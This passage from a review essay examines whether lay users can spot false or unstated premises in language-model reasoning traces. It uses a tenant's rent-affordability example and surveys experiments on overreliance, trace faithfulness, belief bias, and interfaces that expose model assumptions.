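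Readers who find the faulty step may still not understand what is wrong with it. Of the 21 participants who located the error in a plain trace, only 10 chose the right kind of error. None of the 12 who located it in the plan-based format did. The categories may have overlapped, because a wrong premise often produces a wrong number, which a reader could reasonably call an incorrect calculation. But the distinction matters for a hidden assumption. If the tenant blames the step "3,600 divided by 3 is 1,200", she may redo the division, find it correct and dismiss her doubt.

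In a separate task without planted errors, participants also disagreed about which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. For the plain traces, their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 for the step that led most directly to the answer. A trace may contain several supporting facts, so different choices aren't necessarily wrong. Still, readers of the same four lines often focused on different premises, so only some of them might pay attention to a false one.

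### Identifying the steps that influenced the model

A reader who finds a false premise also needs to know whether the answer relied on it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 simple maths problems, then deleted sentences from the traces to see what changed.

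Let q be the problem and s₁, ..., sₙ the sentences of the trace. To test whether an earlier sentence s_c influenced a target sentence s_t, they did the following:

1. They gave the model the problem and every sentence before s_t, except s_c.
2. The model wrote the next sentence, with random variation switched off.
3. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original s_t. A very low rating counted as influence and a very high one as no influence, and the researchers left out the cases in between.

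In symbols, s_c influences s_t if

M(q, s₁ ... s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ ... s_{t−1} without s_c),

where M gives the model's next sentence and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The test can't cover the sentence immediately before the target. If that sentence were missing, the model would simply write it again.

Eighty English-speaking graduates each answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. Each question marked the later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote instead when the influential one was deleted. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question helped.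 On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, the most popular choice was right only about 40 percent of the time.

Some of the correct answers show what the test was measuring. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan its calculation instead of restating the length. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, which would be a natural choice, had no such effect, presumably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself.

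In another case, the model worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced this question was the opening, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight on to state the total cost. Most participants instead chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price.

These effects on what the model wrote are real, and a reader could hardly have guessed them. However, to judge an argument, a reader needs to know which steps logically depend on which, and these effects don't show that. The total for the glasses depends on the discounted price, whatever prompted the model to pause and check. Levy and colleagues measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, and a sentence's meaning can change without changing the calculation.

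The deletion test can also overlook an essential premise. Suppose the tenant's trace reads "She takes home 3,600. A third of that is 1,200. The rent of 1,000 is below the limit." If a researcher deletes the first sentence, the model still has the 3,600 in her question and may make the same assumption again. The conclusion would then stay the same, and the researcher would infer that the premise had no influence, although the argument needs it. Altering the premise and checking the final answer, as in Jia and Mu's experiment, would be more informative. The deletion test also can't be used on a premise that the trace never states.

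Participants scored 37.8 percent on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent on those from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that participants weren't simply guessing. They may have been choosing the sentences that logically support the target, while the model's next words depended on something else.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace should not be taken at face value as an account of how the model works. Their results support this with respect to faithfulness, at least for these two models on simple maths problems, but provide much less evidence about validity. The tenant can recognise "she takes home 3,600" as false without knowing which sentence led the model to write it, though she can't be sure from reading the trace that correcting that claim would change the answer.

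### Why readers miss what isn't there

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by checking it against the image. To find an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it is missing. Psychologists have studied several habits that make readers less likely to do this.

One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, give this example:

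- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are flowers.

People regularly accept this argument, but the conclusion would follow only if everything that needs water were a flower. Replacing "roses" with "humans" makes the flaw obvious, because the conclusion is then that humans are flowers. Both versions rely on the same false, unstated premise, but people have no reason to look for it when the conclusion is true, as it is for roses. The tenant likewise has no reason to look for a false premise when she asks about a rent of 800 euros and gets a correct yes.

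According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, participants in a study by Evans and colleagues accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time. Unbelievable conclusions also led them to reject some valid arguments, but this effect was weaker.

Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several explanations. On the selective scrutiny account, people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. On another account, people rely on belief only after finding that the premises allow a conclusion but don't require it. According to mental-model theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true. If a believable conclusion holds in that situation, they accept it, and they search for counterexamples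 only if the conclusion seems wrong. On this theory, the tenant imagines a month in which 3,600 euros arrives in her account, sees that she can afford the rent, and never imagines a month in which tax is deducted first.

If readers scrutinize selectively, they should be better at telling flawed traces from sound ones when they dislike the verdict. The moral judgment experiment doesn't show this for omissions. Readers flagged traces with an omission more often than clean traces, by 27 percentage points when the verdict matched the label and by 21 when it didn't. They objected more often to unwelcome verdicts, but they were no better at telling the two kinds of trace apart. Each of these percentages comes from about 100 people, so the test is rough.

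People who accept a bad argument may still feel some doubt. *Biased but in Doubt* cites work by Quayle and Ball in which participants were less confident when they wrongly accepted invalid arguments than when they judged valid ones. If the same happened with reasoning traces, readers who missed an error should have trusted the trace less than readers of a clean trace did. Park and colleagues found no distinguishable difference in trust between these two groups, though a single trust rating may be too blunt to detect slight unease.

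The Moses illusion shows that people can overlook a false premise even when they know the facts. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that in the first study of the effect, by Erickson and Mattson, people who knew the correct name still gave such answers to 52.3 percent of the distorted questions.

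To test whether people notice the mistake but answer anyway to be helpful, Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an answer and warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. In their first experiment, 98 students still answered 49 percent of the distorted questions as if they contained no mistake. They chose "can't say" for 39 percent of the distorted questions and 11 percent of the sound ones. Some errors may reflect ignorance, because other students from the same population knew the relevant name only about 70 percent of the time. In later experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort is not the main cause.

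A leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the error, but the illusion disappears when the name is "Nixon". Gross pay and take-home pay are also similar, since both are monthly sums in euros that a person would call "my income". Expertise reduces the illusion, so an accountant would be more likely than the tenant to question the word "income".

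The grammar of a sentence also affects whether readers notice an error in it. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that people process information less thoroughly when a sentence presupposes it than when the sentence asserts it. The question about the Ark presupposes that Moses was there and asks only about the number of animals. When Erickson and Mattson instead asked whether a statement beginning with Moses was true, the error rate fell to 26.5 percent. By analogy, the premise should be easier to miss in "her take-home pay of 3,600 allows a rent of 1,200" than in "3,600 is her take-home pay", although both state it. If the trace leaves the premise out, she has even less to notice.

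Readers may also explain a problem away. *Reasoning about possibilities* gives the example of people who are told that if a pilot falls from a plane, the pilot dies, and also that this pilot fell from a plane but did not die. People notice the conflict, but they usually invent a reason the pilot survived, such as a deep snowdrift or a plane that was still on the ground, instead of revising the general claim.

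Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden conflicts*, found in five studies that people who had come up with an explanation for an inconsistency between a general claim and a second statement were then worse at detecting the inconsistency. Control groups that judged which of the events was more surprising did not show this effect, so thinking about the statements was not enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that the explanation makes people read the general claim as true by default, with exceptions, so the two statements no longer seem to conflict.

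The tenant might do this if she knows she takes home 2,700 euros and sees 3,600 in the trace. She could decide that the model counted a bonus, or that it allowed for tax in a step it didn't show. Either explanation would make the trace seem consistent and give her a reason to stop checking. In the experiments, though, people made up the explanations themselves. None of these studies tested whether a ready-made explanation in a model's fluent prose has the same effect.

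## Experiments on whether seeing the reasoning improves users' decisions

Participants in some of those experiments had to name the faulty step in a trace, whereas the tenant has to decide whether she can afford the flat. Other researchers have therefore given people a model's answer, with or without the reasoning, and measured how good their decisions were.

Average accuracy can mislead in these experiments, because anything that makes people more willing to follow a model helps them whenever the model is right. Results are more informative if they show separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones (overreliance).

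### Logic problems with a summary or a full trace

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people in the United States solve ten logic problems modelled on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem. The researchers chose problems on which the models they used had got five out of ten right. One group saw only the model's answer, another also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see the answer.

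| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they believed they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average confidence in their own answers | 80.7% | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Confidence minus share solved | 18.9 points | 22.2 points | 26.5 points |
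| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

People who saw the summary trusted the chatbot more than people who saw only the answer, but they didn't solve more problems. People in every group believed they had solved about eight, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

The last two rows describe calibration, the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. The Brier score is the average of

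(c − y)²,

where c is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who reported 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25, which beats the average in all three groups. Participants were only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and seeing the reasoning did not widen this difference.

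The full-trace group did worst on most of these measures, but the trace may not be the reason. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model for this group. Both models had solved five problems beforehand, but one may still make more convincing mistakes than the other. This was also the only group with the button. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the trace did harm despite the button, which should have encouraged people to think for themselves. But participants could move on without pressing it, and some may have missed a right answer that way.

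The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner, since both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. Their tasks still differed slightly, because only people who saw reasoning had to rate it after each problem. That should have made them pay more attention to the reasoning, but they did no better than people who saw only the answer.

Not all participants simply copied the model. Someone who always followed it would have solved five problems, assuming it gave the same answers as it had beforehand. On that assumption, the answer-only group's average of 6.18 means that its members solved, on average, at least 1.18 of the five problems the model got wrong, compared with at least 1.11 for the summary group and 0.46 for the full-trace group. In the full-trace group, 35 percent said they had mainly taken their answers from the chatbot, and 21 percent said they had worked out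 their own answer first and then compared. In the summary group, the figures were 28 and 29 percent.

These scores cover all kinds of wrong answers, so they don't show how well people did when the model's mistake came from an unstated premise.

### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Two other experiments report separate figures for right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem, so most of them are non-expert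 users in the sense used here.

Each participant saw the answer in one of five formats: alone, with R1's full trace, with a summary of the trace, with an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or with arguments for and against the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which were paragraphs of supporting facts rather than reasoning traces.

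| Questions | What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems | Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Exam problems | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Factual questions | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
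| Factual questions | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Factual questions | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Factual questions | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, when people saw only the answer. It was 41.9 percent with the full trace and 40.9 percent with the arguments for and against. The full trace raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points without raising the acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

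They also describe the two-sided format as the only one that improved people's judgment of both right and wrong answers, but their own figures show that the summary did too. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. The two-sided format's advantage in rejecting wrong answers is also about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

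Kim and colleagues had many more participants, and their results are less favourable to explanations. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Showing sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Overall, people agreed more often with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

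Whether an explanation helps on balance depends on how often the model is right. If a is that share, the user's accuracy is

a × (right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (1 − wrong answers accepted).

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, the rates in the table imply that users would decide correctly in 63 percent of cases with the answer alone and 72 percent with an explanation. If a study reported only this total, the explanation would look like a success. But users would also accept 83 percent of the wrong answers, up from 78 percent. Explanations may therefore help the tenant over many questions while making her more likely to accept the wrong answer when the model mistakes her gross pay for her take-home pay.

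### Contradictions, sources and follow-up questions

In three of the 12 questions that Kim and colleagues used, the explanation for the wrong answer happened to contradict itself. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves, since only those three had contradictions.

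The contradictions helped some readers reject the answer, but most still accepted it even though the text disproved it. In Park and colleagues' study, readers were told to look for errors and flagged 69 percent of contradictions. People who only want an answer may read less carefully.

A hidden assumption usually gives the reader even fewer clues. A trace that treats 3,600 euros as take-home pay throughout never contradicts itself, so the figure for consistent explanations is the better estimate of how the tenant would respond. It is still a rough estimate, because the experiment did not separate wrong answers based on a false premise from other wrong answers.

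The sources helped partly because they were real and mostly accurate, which the links in actual products sometimes aren't. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. However, the people who opened sources may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The tenant needs to check her payslip, and a link to an article about the one-third rule would not lead her to it.

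Participants could also write a follow-up question, although they never saw a reply. They did so 71 percent of the time when a right answer came alone, 28 percent when it came with an explanation, and 13 percent when it came with both an explanation and sources. The pattern was similar for wrong answers, with the rate falling from 65 to 28 percent when an explanation was present. This matters for hidden assumptions because asking a question is one of the few ways to bring out a premise that the text omits.

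### Does expertise help?

People who do the same work as a model should be best able to judge its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two scans per case. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

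The table shows how each format changed the radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone, and how often they gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list format, GPT-4's first suggestion counts as its diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed: diagnosis and explanation right | Followed: only diagnosis right | Followed: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
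| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped them spot its errors. The list of diagnoses was far worse, perhaps because a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others.

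Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 points. The reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that allows for this. However, it had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though they point out that this removes the cases where the format made the most difference. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would have raised their scores.

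The cases with a right diagnosis and a wrong explanation most resemble the tenant's question about a rent of 800 euros, where the answer "yes" is correct but the premise is false. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 94 percent of these cases, slightly more often than when the explanation was also right. Agreeing was the correct decision, and some radiologists may have noticed the flaw and reached the diagnosis on their own. But their diagnoses alone give no sign that the reasoning was flawed.

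No lay readers took part, so the study can't show how much the radiologists' training helped. Palod and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison because participants said before each problem whether they knew the answer. The table gives the share of correct judgments about the model's answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
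| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without a reasoning trace, while the others did better with one. Each format had only about 200 judgments, split across the three levels, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, the people who most needed help were right at most 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

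Users' knowledge of language models matters as well as their knowledge of the subject. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them about it. Nine thought that, at least in some cases, its explanations were fairly faithful to how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about such models firmly rejected this. Someone who believes an explanation shows how the model reached its answer is likely to conclude that a premise it doesn't mention played no part.

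### How complete the reasoning seems

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* compares what readers find clear with what is useful for training other models. The researchers used questions about which events overlapped in time and four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek-R1's traces
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations that a model wrote afterwards, with the trace in front of it
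- traces that a program built from the relevant facts, which were correct by design

The researchers trained four small models on each of four kinds of reasoning trace. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Then 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
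| Steps were easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Readers gave R1's traces the lowest ratings for clarity and found them by far the most demanding. The study did not test whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, so it provides no direct evidence about their decisions.

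The second row is the most relevant to hidden assumptions. Readers thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the traces, even though condensing a long trace into a summary of under 100 words almost always drops steps. They were probably judging how smoothly the text ran, since a full trace contains false starts and repetitions that can look like gaps. The tenant could likewise think a summary was complete even if it left out "net salary".

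The researchers recommend leaving traces to the models and writing separate explanations for users. These explanations would be easier to read, but users could lose access to the only text where a false premise was written down. In one format of the exam experiment, a second model wrote an argument for each answer. People called this format helpful more often than any other, at 83 percent, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it.

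Participants in that experiment judged answers more accurately when they found the full trace unhelpful. When they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their judgments were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent of their judgments were correct. The figures imply that about 45 percent of the answers with a "helpful" trace were wrong, compared with 56 percent of the others. A trace's perceived helpfulness was therefore a weak clue to whether the answer was correct, and participants who found the trace helpful relied on it too heavily.

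### What readers can check, and at what cost

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. This would explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others.

Suppose a person asks a model whether there is a way through a maze and gets the answer yes. With only that answer, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through. Similarly, some mathematical problems may take extremely long to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

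Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did not outperform both in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the experiments' results.

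The account also fits the newer studies. Links reduced overreliance in the experiment where readers could check a population figure by opening one. Checking a reasoning trace for a hard physics problem takes much of the knowledge needed to solve it, and people without that knowledge stayed close to chance.

Even people who can check an AI's advice may not do so if checking takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with an explanation as without one. Explanations reduced this overreliance on harder mazes, which took more work to solve alone. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned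 them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously.

A simplified version of this trade-off is that a reader checks if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the probability, as the reader sees it, that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the tenant puts p at 5 percent and a wrong decision would cost her 1,000 euros. If reading the trace has a 28 percent chance of exposing an omitted premise, the rate estimated earlier from Park and colleagues' experiment, it is worth 14 euros to her. Looking at her payslip is worth 50 euros, because it would settle the matter. But she has to know that the payslip is what she should look at, and a trace that says "assuming this is her net salary" would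 tell her.

This account predicts that long, effortful explanations increase overreliance, because a long trace raises c and fewer people should therefore check it. Fernandes and colleagues take the account to predict that such explanations reduce overreliance, so they present their results as evidence against it. The full-trace group's poor scores in fact fit the account's prediction, but the different model and the button make those scores weak evidence either way.

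The maze experiments leave out the main difficulty with hidden assumptions. All the walls of a maze are visible, so a person who carefully follows the path will almost certainly find the mistake. When a trace omits a premise, the chance of finding the mistake can be low however carefully someone reads. A higher reward for the right answer may only make people read the trace more carefully, without helping them find the missing premise.

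Checking an answer is also different from checking the premise behind it. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions, since an explanation that lets the reader check the answer is useful even if the model didn't reason that way. This is true for the flat at 800 euros, because the tenant can work out the share herself to confirm that the answer is yes.

However, they limit the claim to single decisions and accept that a faithful explanation may help someone predict how a system will perform on other cases, such as the flat at 1,000 euros. Unless the tenant learns which income the model used, she has to work out the share again for every flat.

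## Trials of interfaces and methods that bring assumptions to the surface

The tenant would not have to redo the sum for every flat if the words "counted 3,600 as take-home pay" appeared next to the answer. Researchers have tried to show users such assumptions by changing the display, the user's task or the model itself. Some tested these changes on people, while others measured only how models behave on benchmarks.

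### Interactive displays of the trace

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, turned step-by-step solutions to school maths problems into interactive pages. They showed 125 American undergraduates ten solutions each, in one of four formats. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

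| Format | Judged correctly | Named the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of quantities and operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than the average in any group. The scores imply that people detected roughly 71 to 82 percent of the errors with plain text and 84 to 95 percent with the graph, depending on how they judged the one sound solution. The graph group found more errors, but one sound solution per person provides very little evidence about false alarms.

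The time savings are doubtful. No two formats differed significantly in speed, and Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, localization and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. It is also unclear which feature helped, because all three interactive formats placed the problem and a summary of its key numbers next to the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. The three did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the summary and the colours may have mattered more than the graph.

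These students could easily have solved the problems themselves, so they differed from non-expert users. Eight of the nine kinds of error were in the text. The ninth was a missing step, and no format had a clear advantage for it, but each person saw only one example. For the tenant, such a page would list "monthly income: 3,600" and colour that number wherever it appeared. She could easily follow it from her question to the answer, and the words "net salary" would be easier to spot if the trace contained them. If the trace didn't contain them, the summary would only repeat her own ambiguous figure.

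These pages leave all the checking to the reader. ReasonDiag, the system that *When the Chain Breaks* introduces, also marks suspicious steps. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and links each one to the earlier sentences it relies on.
2. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence. It flags a claim if the sources contradict it or each other, or if it finds none.
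3. A language model translates each step and its premises into formulas, and a logic program tests whether the step follows. An unstated assumption makes this test fail.

The third stage can in principle catch a premise that isn't written anywhere. "The rent is within a third of her take-home pay" doesn't follow from "she earns 3,600", so the program should flag it. But, as with the proof checker described earlier, whatever writes the formulas could supply the missing premise itself. Even a correct flag would show the tenant only the premises the step relied on, and she would have to work out what was missing. Participants in the evaluation asked for separate labels for missing and contradictory evidence, which would help with this.

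ReasonDiag's flags are often wrong. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found 80 percent of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-5, judging each sentence directly, found 66 percent, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. About 44 percent of ReasonDiag's false alarms were steps it flagged because they relied on an earlier step it had wrongly flagged. The designers accept the false alarms, arguing that checking a short list of flags is easier than searching a whole trace. On the longest trace, however, about 19 in 20 flags were false.

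Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to diagnose two reasoning traces each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The paper concludes that the system works better than reading plain text, but nobody in the evaluation worked from plain text alone, and the paper reports ratings rather than how many errors people found.

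One of the two cases does show how such a display can expose an assumption in the text. Asked how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, DeepSeek-R1 recalled some statistics and marked them as uncertain, but its later steps repeated them as facts. A participant who knew little about the subject followed the links back from the answer and found the original doubt. The tenant could do the same if her trace began with "that could be before tax" and then dropped the question, as long as the product gave the system the full trace or a detailed summary.

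### Editable lists of assumptions

A more direct approach is to list the assumptions and let the user correct them. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents two such tools for people who analyse data with a language model. One worked through the analysis in small steps and showed editable assumptions next to the code for each step. The other set out its assumptions about the input and output, then a plan, then the code, and users could edit all three. Eighteen people tried both tools and an ordinary chat version. They reported more control with the two tools and found the analysis easier to check and correct.

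Those are the participants' own impressions, and they don't show how many false assumptions people caught. Still, the design is well suited to exposing hidden assumptions. The tenant would see "Income of 3,600 is take-home pay" in the text and would only have to recognise it as false, which is much easier than noticing an unstated assumption. The model also uses the list when it writes its code, so an edit can change the result. The list is therefore more closely tied to the result than an explanation the model writes afterwards.

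The list can still leave out a premise that the model never distinguished from its alternatives. It can also be too long, since most assumptions are harmless and reading each one takes some attention. A tool could shorten it by listing only the assumptions that would change the answer if they were false. The list would then include the assumption about take-home pay for a rent of 1,200 euros but not for a rent of 800.

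### Changing what the user does

Three other methods require no new product. The tenant can answer the question herself before reading the model's answer, ask what must be true for that answer to hold, or change one input and ask again.

If she answers first, she divides 2,700 by 3, gets a limit of 900 euros and sees that the model's "yes" to 1,200 can't be right. At 800 euros, both answers are yes, so she learns nothing about the premise. If she has forgotten about tax, she will also say yes to 1,200 and feel reassured that the model agrees. Someone who can't work out an answer has nothing to compare with the model's.

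Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people who made decisions with a simulated AI. One design had people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

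People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to adopt them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. The test didn't distinguish wrong advice based on an unstated premise from other wrong advice. The answer button in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment was a design of this kind, but they didn't test its effect separately.

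Asking a model what must be true for its advice to hold is a better way to protect the user's decision than to find out what the model assumed. Suppose a model tells a tenant she can afford a flat because it assumes her take-home pay is 3,600 euros. If the rent is 1,200 euros, a correct reply is that her pay must be at least 3,600, which she will recognise as false. If the rent is 800, a correct reply is that her pay must be at least 2,400. This is true, so she can safely take the flat, but she still doesn't know that the model assumed 3,600.

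Changing an input reveals more. The tenant can ask for the highest rent the model would approve, even if she has no suspicion about tax. If the model applies the one-third rule correctly, the highest rent r reveals the income y that it used:

y = 3r.

A reply of 1,200 gives 3,600, and she then has to notice only that this is not what reaches her bank account.

To find out why the model used 3,600, she can ask two more questions about a rent of 1,000 euros. The table shows the expected answers.

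| Question | Mistakes 3,600 for take-home pay | Applies the rule to pay before tax | Deducts tax unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I earn 3,600 a month. Is 1,000 at most a third of my income?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I earn 3,600 a month before tax. Is 1,000 at most a third of my income?" | No | Yes | No |

A yes followed by a no points to the false premise about her pay. Two yeses mean the model either treats the rule as being about pay before tax or just divides whatever numbers it gets. She should ask each question a few times, starting a new conversation each time, because a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones.

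This method can reveal a premise whether it appears in visible text, hidden text or no text at all. But it takes several prompts, and she has to think of tax herself before she can ask the second question. Jia and Mu, Arcuschin and colleagues, and others have used similar comparisons to study models. Their results show that the method can work for researchers, but they don't show that lay users would choose the right input to change.

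### Training models to ask

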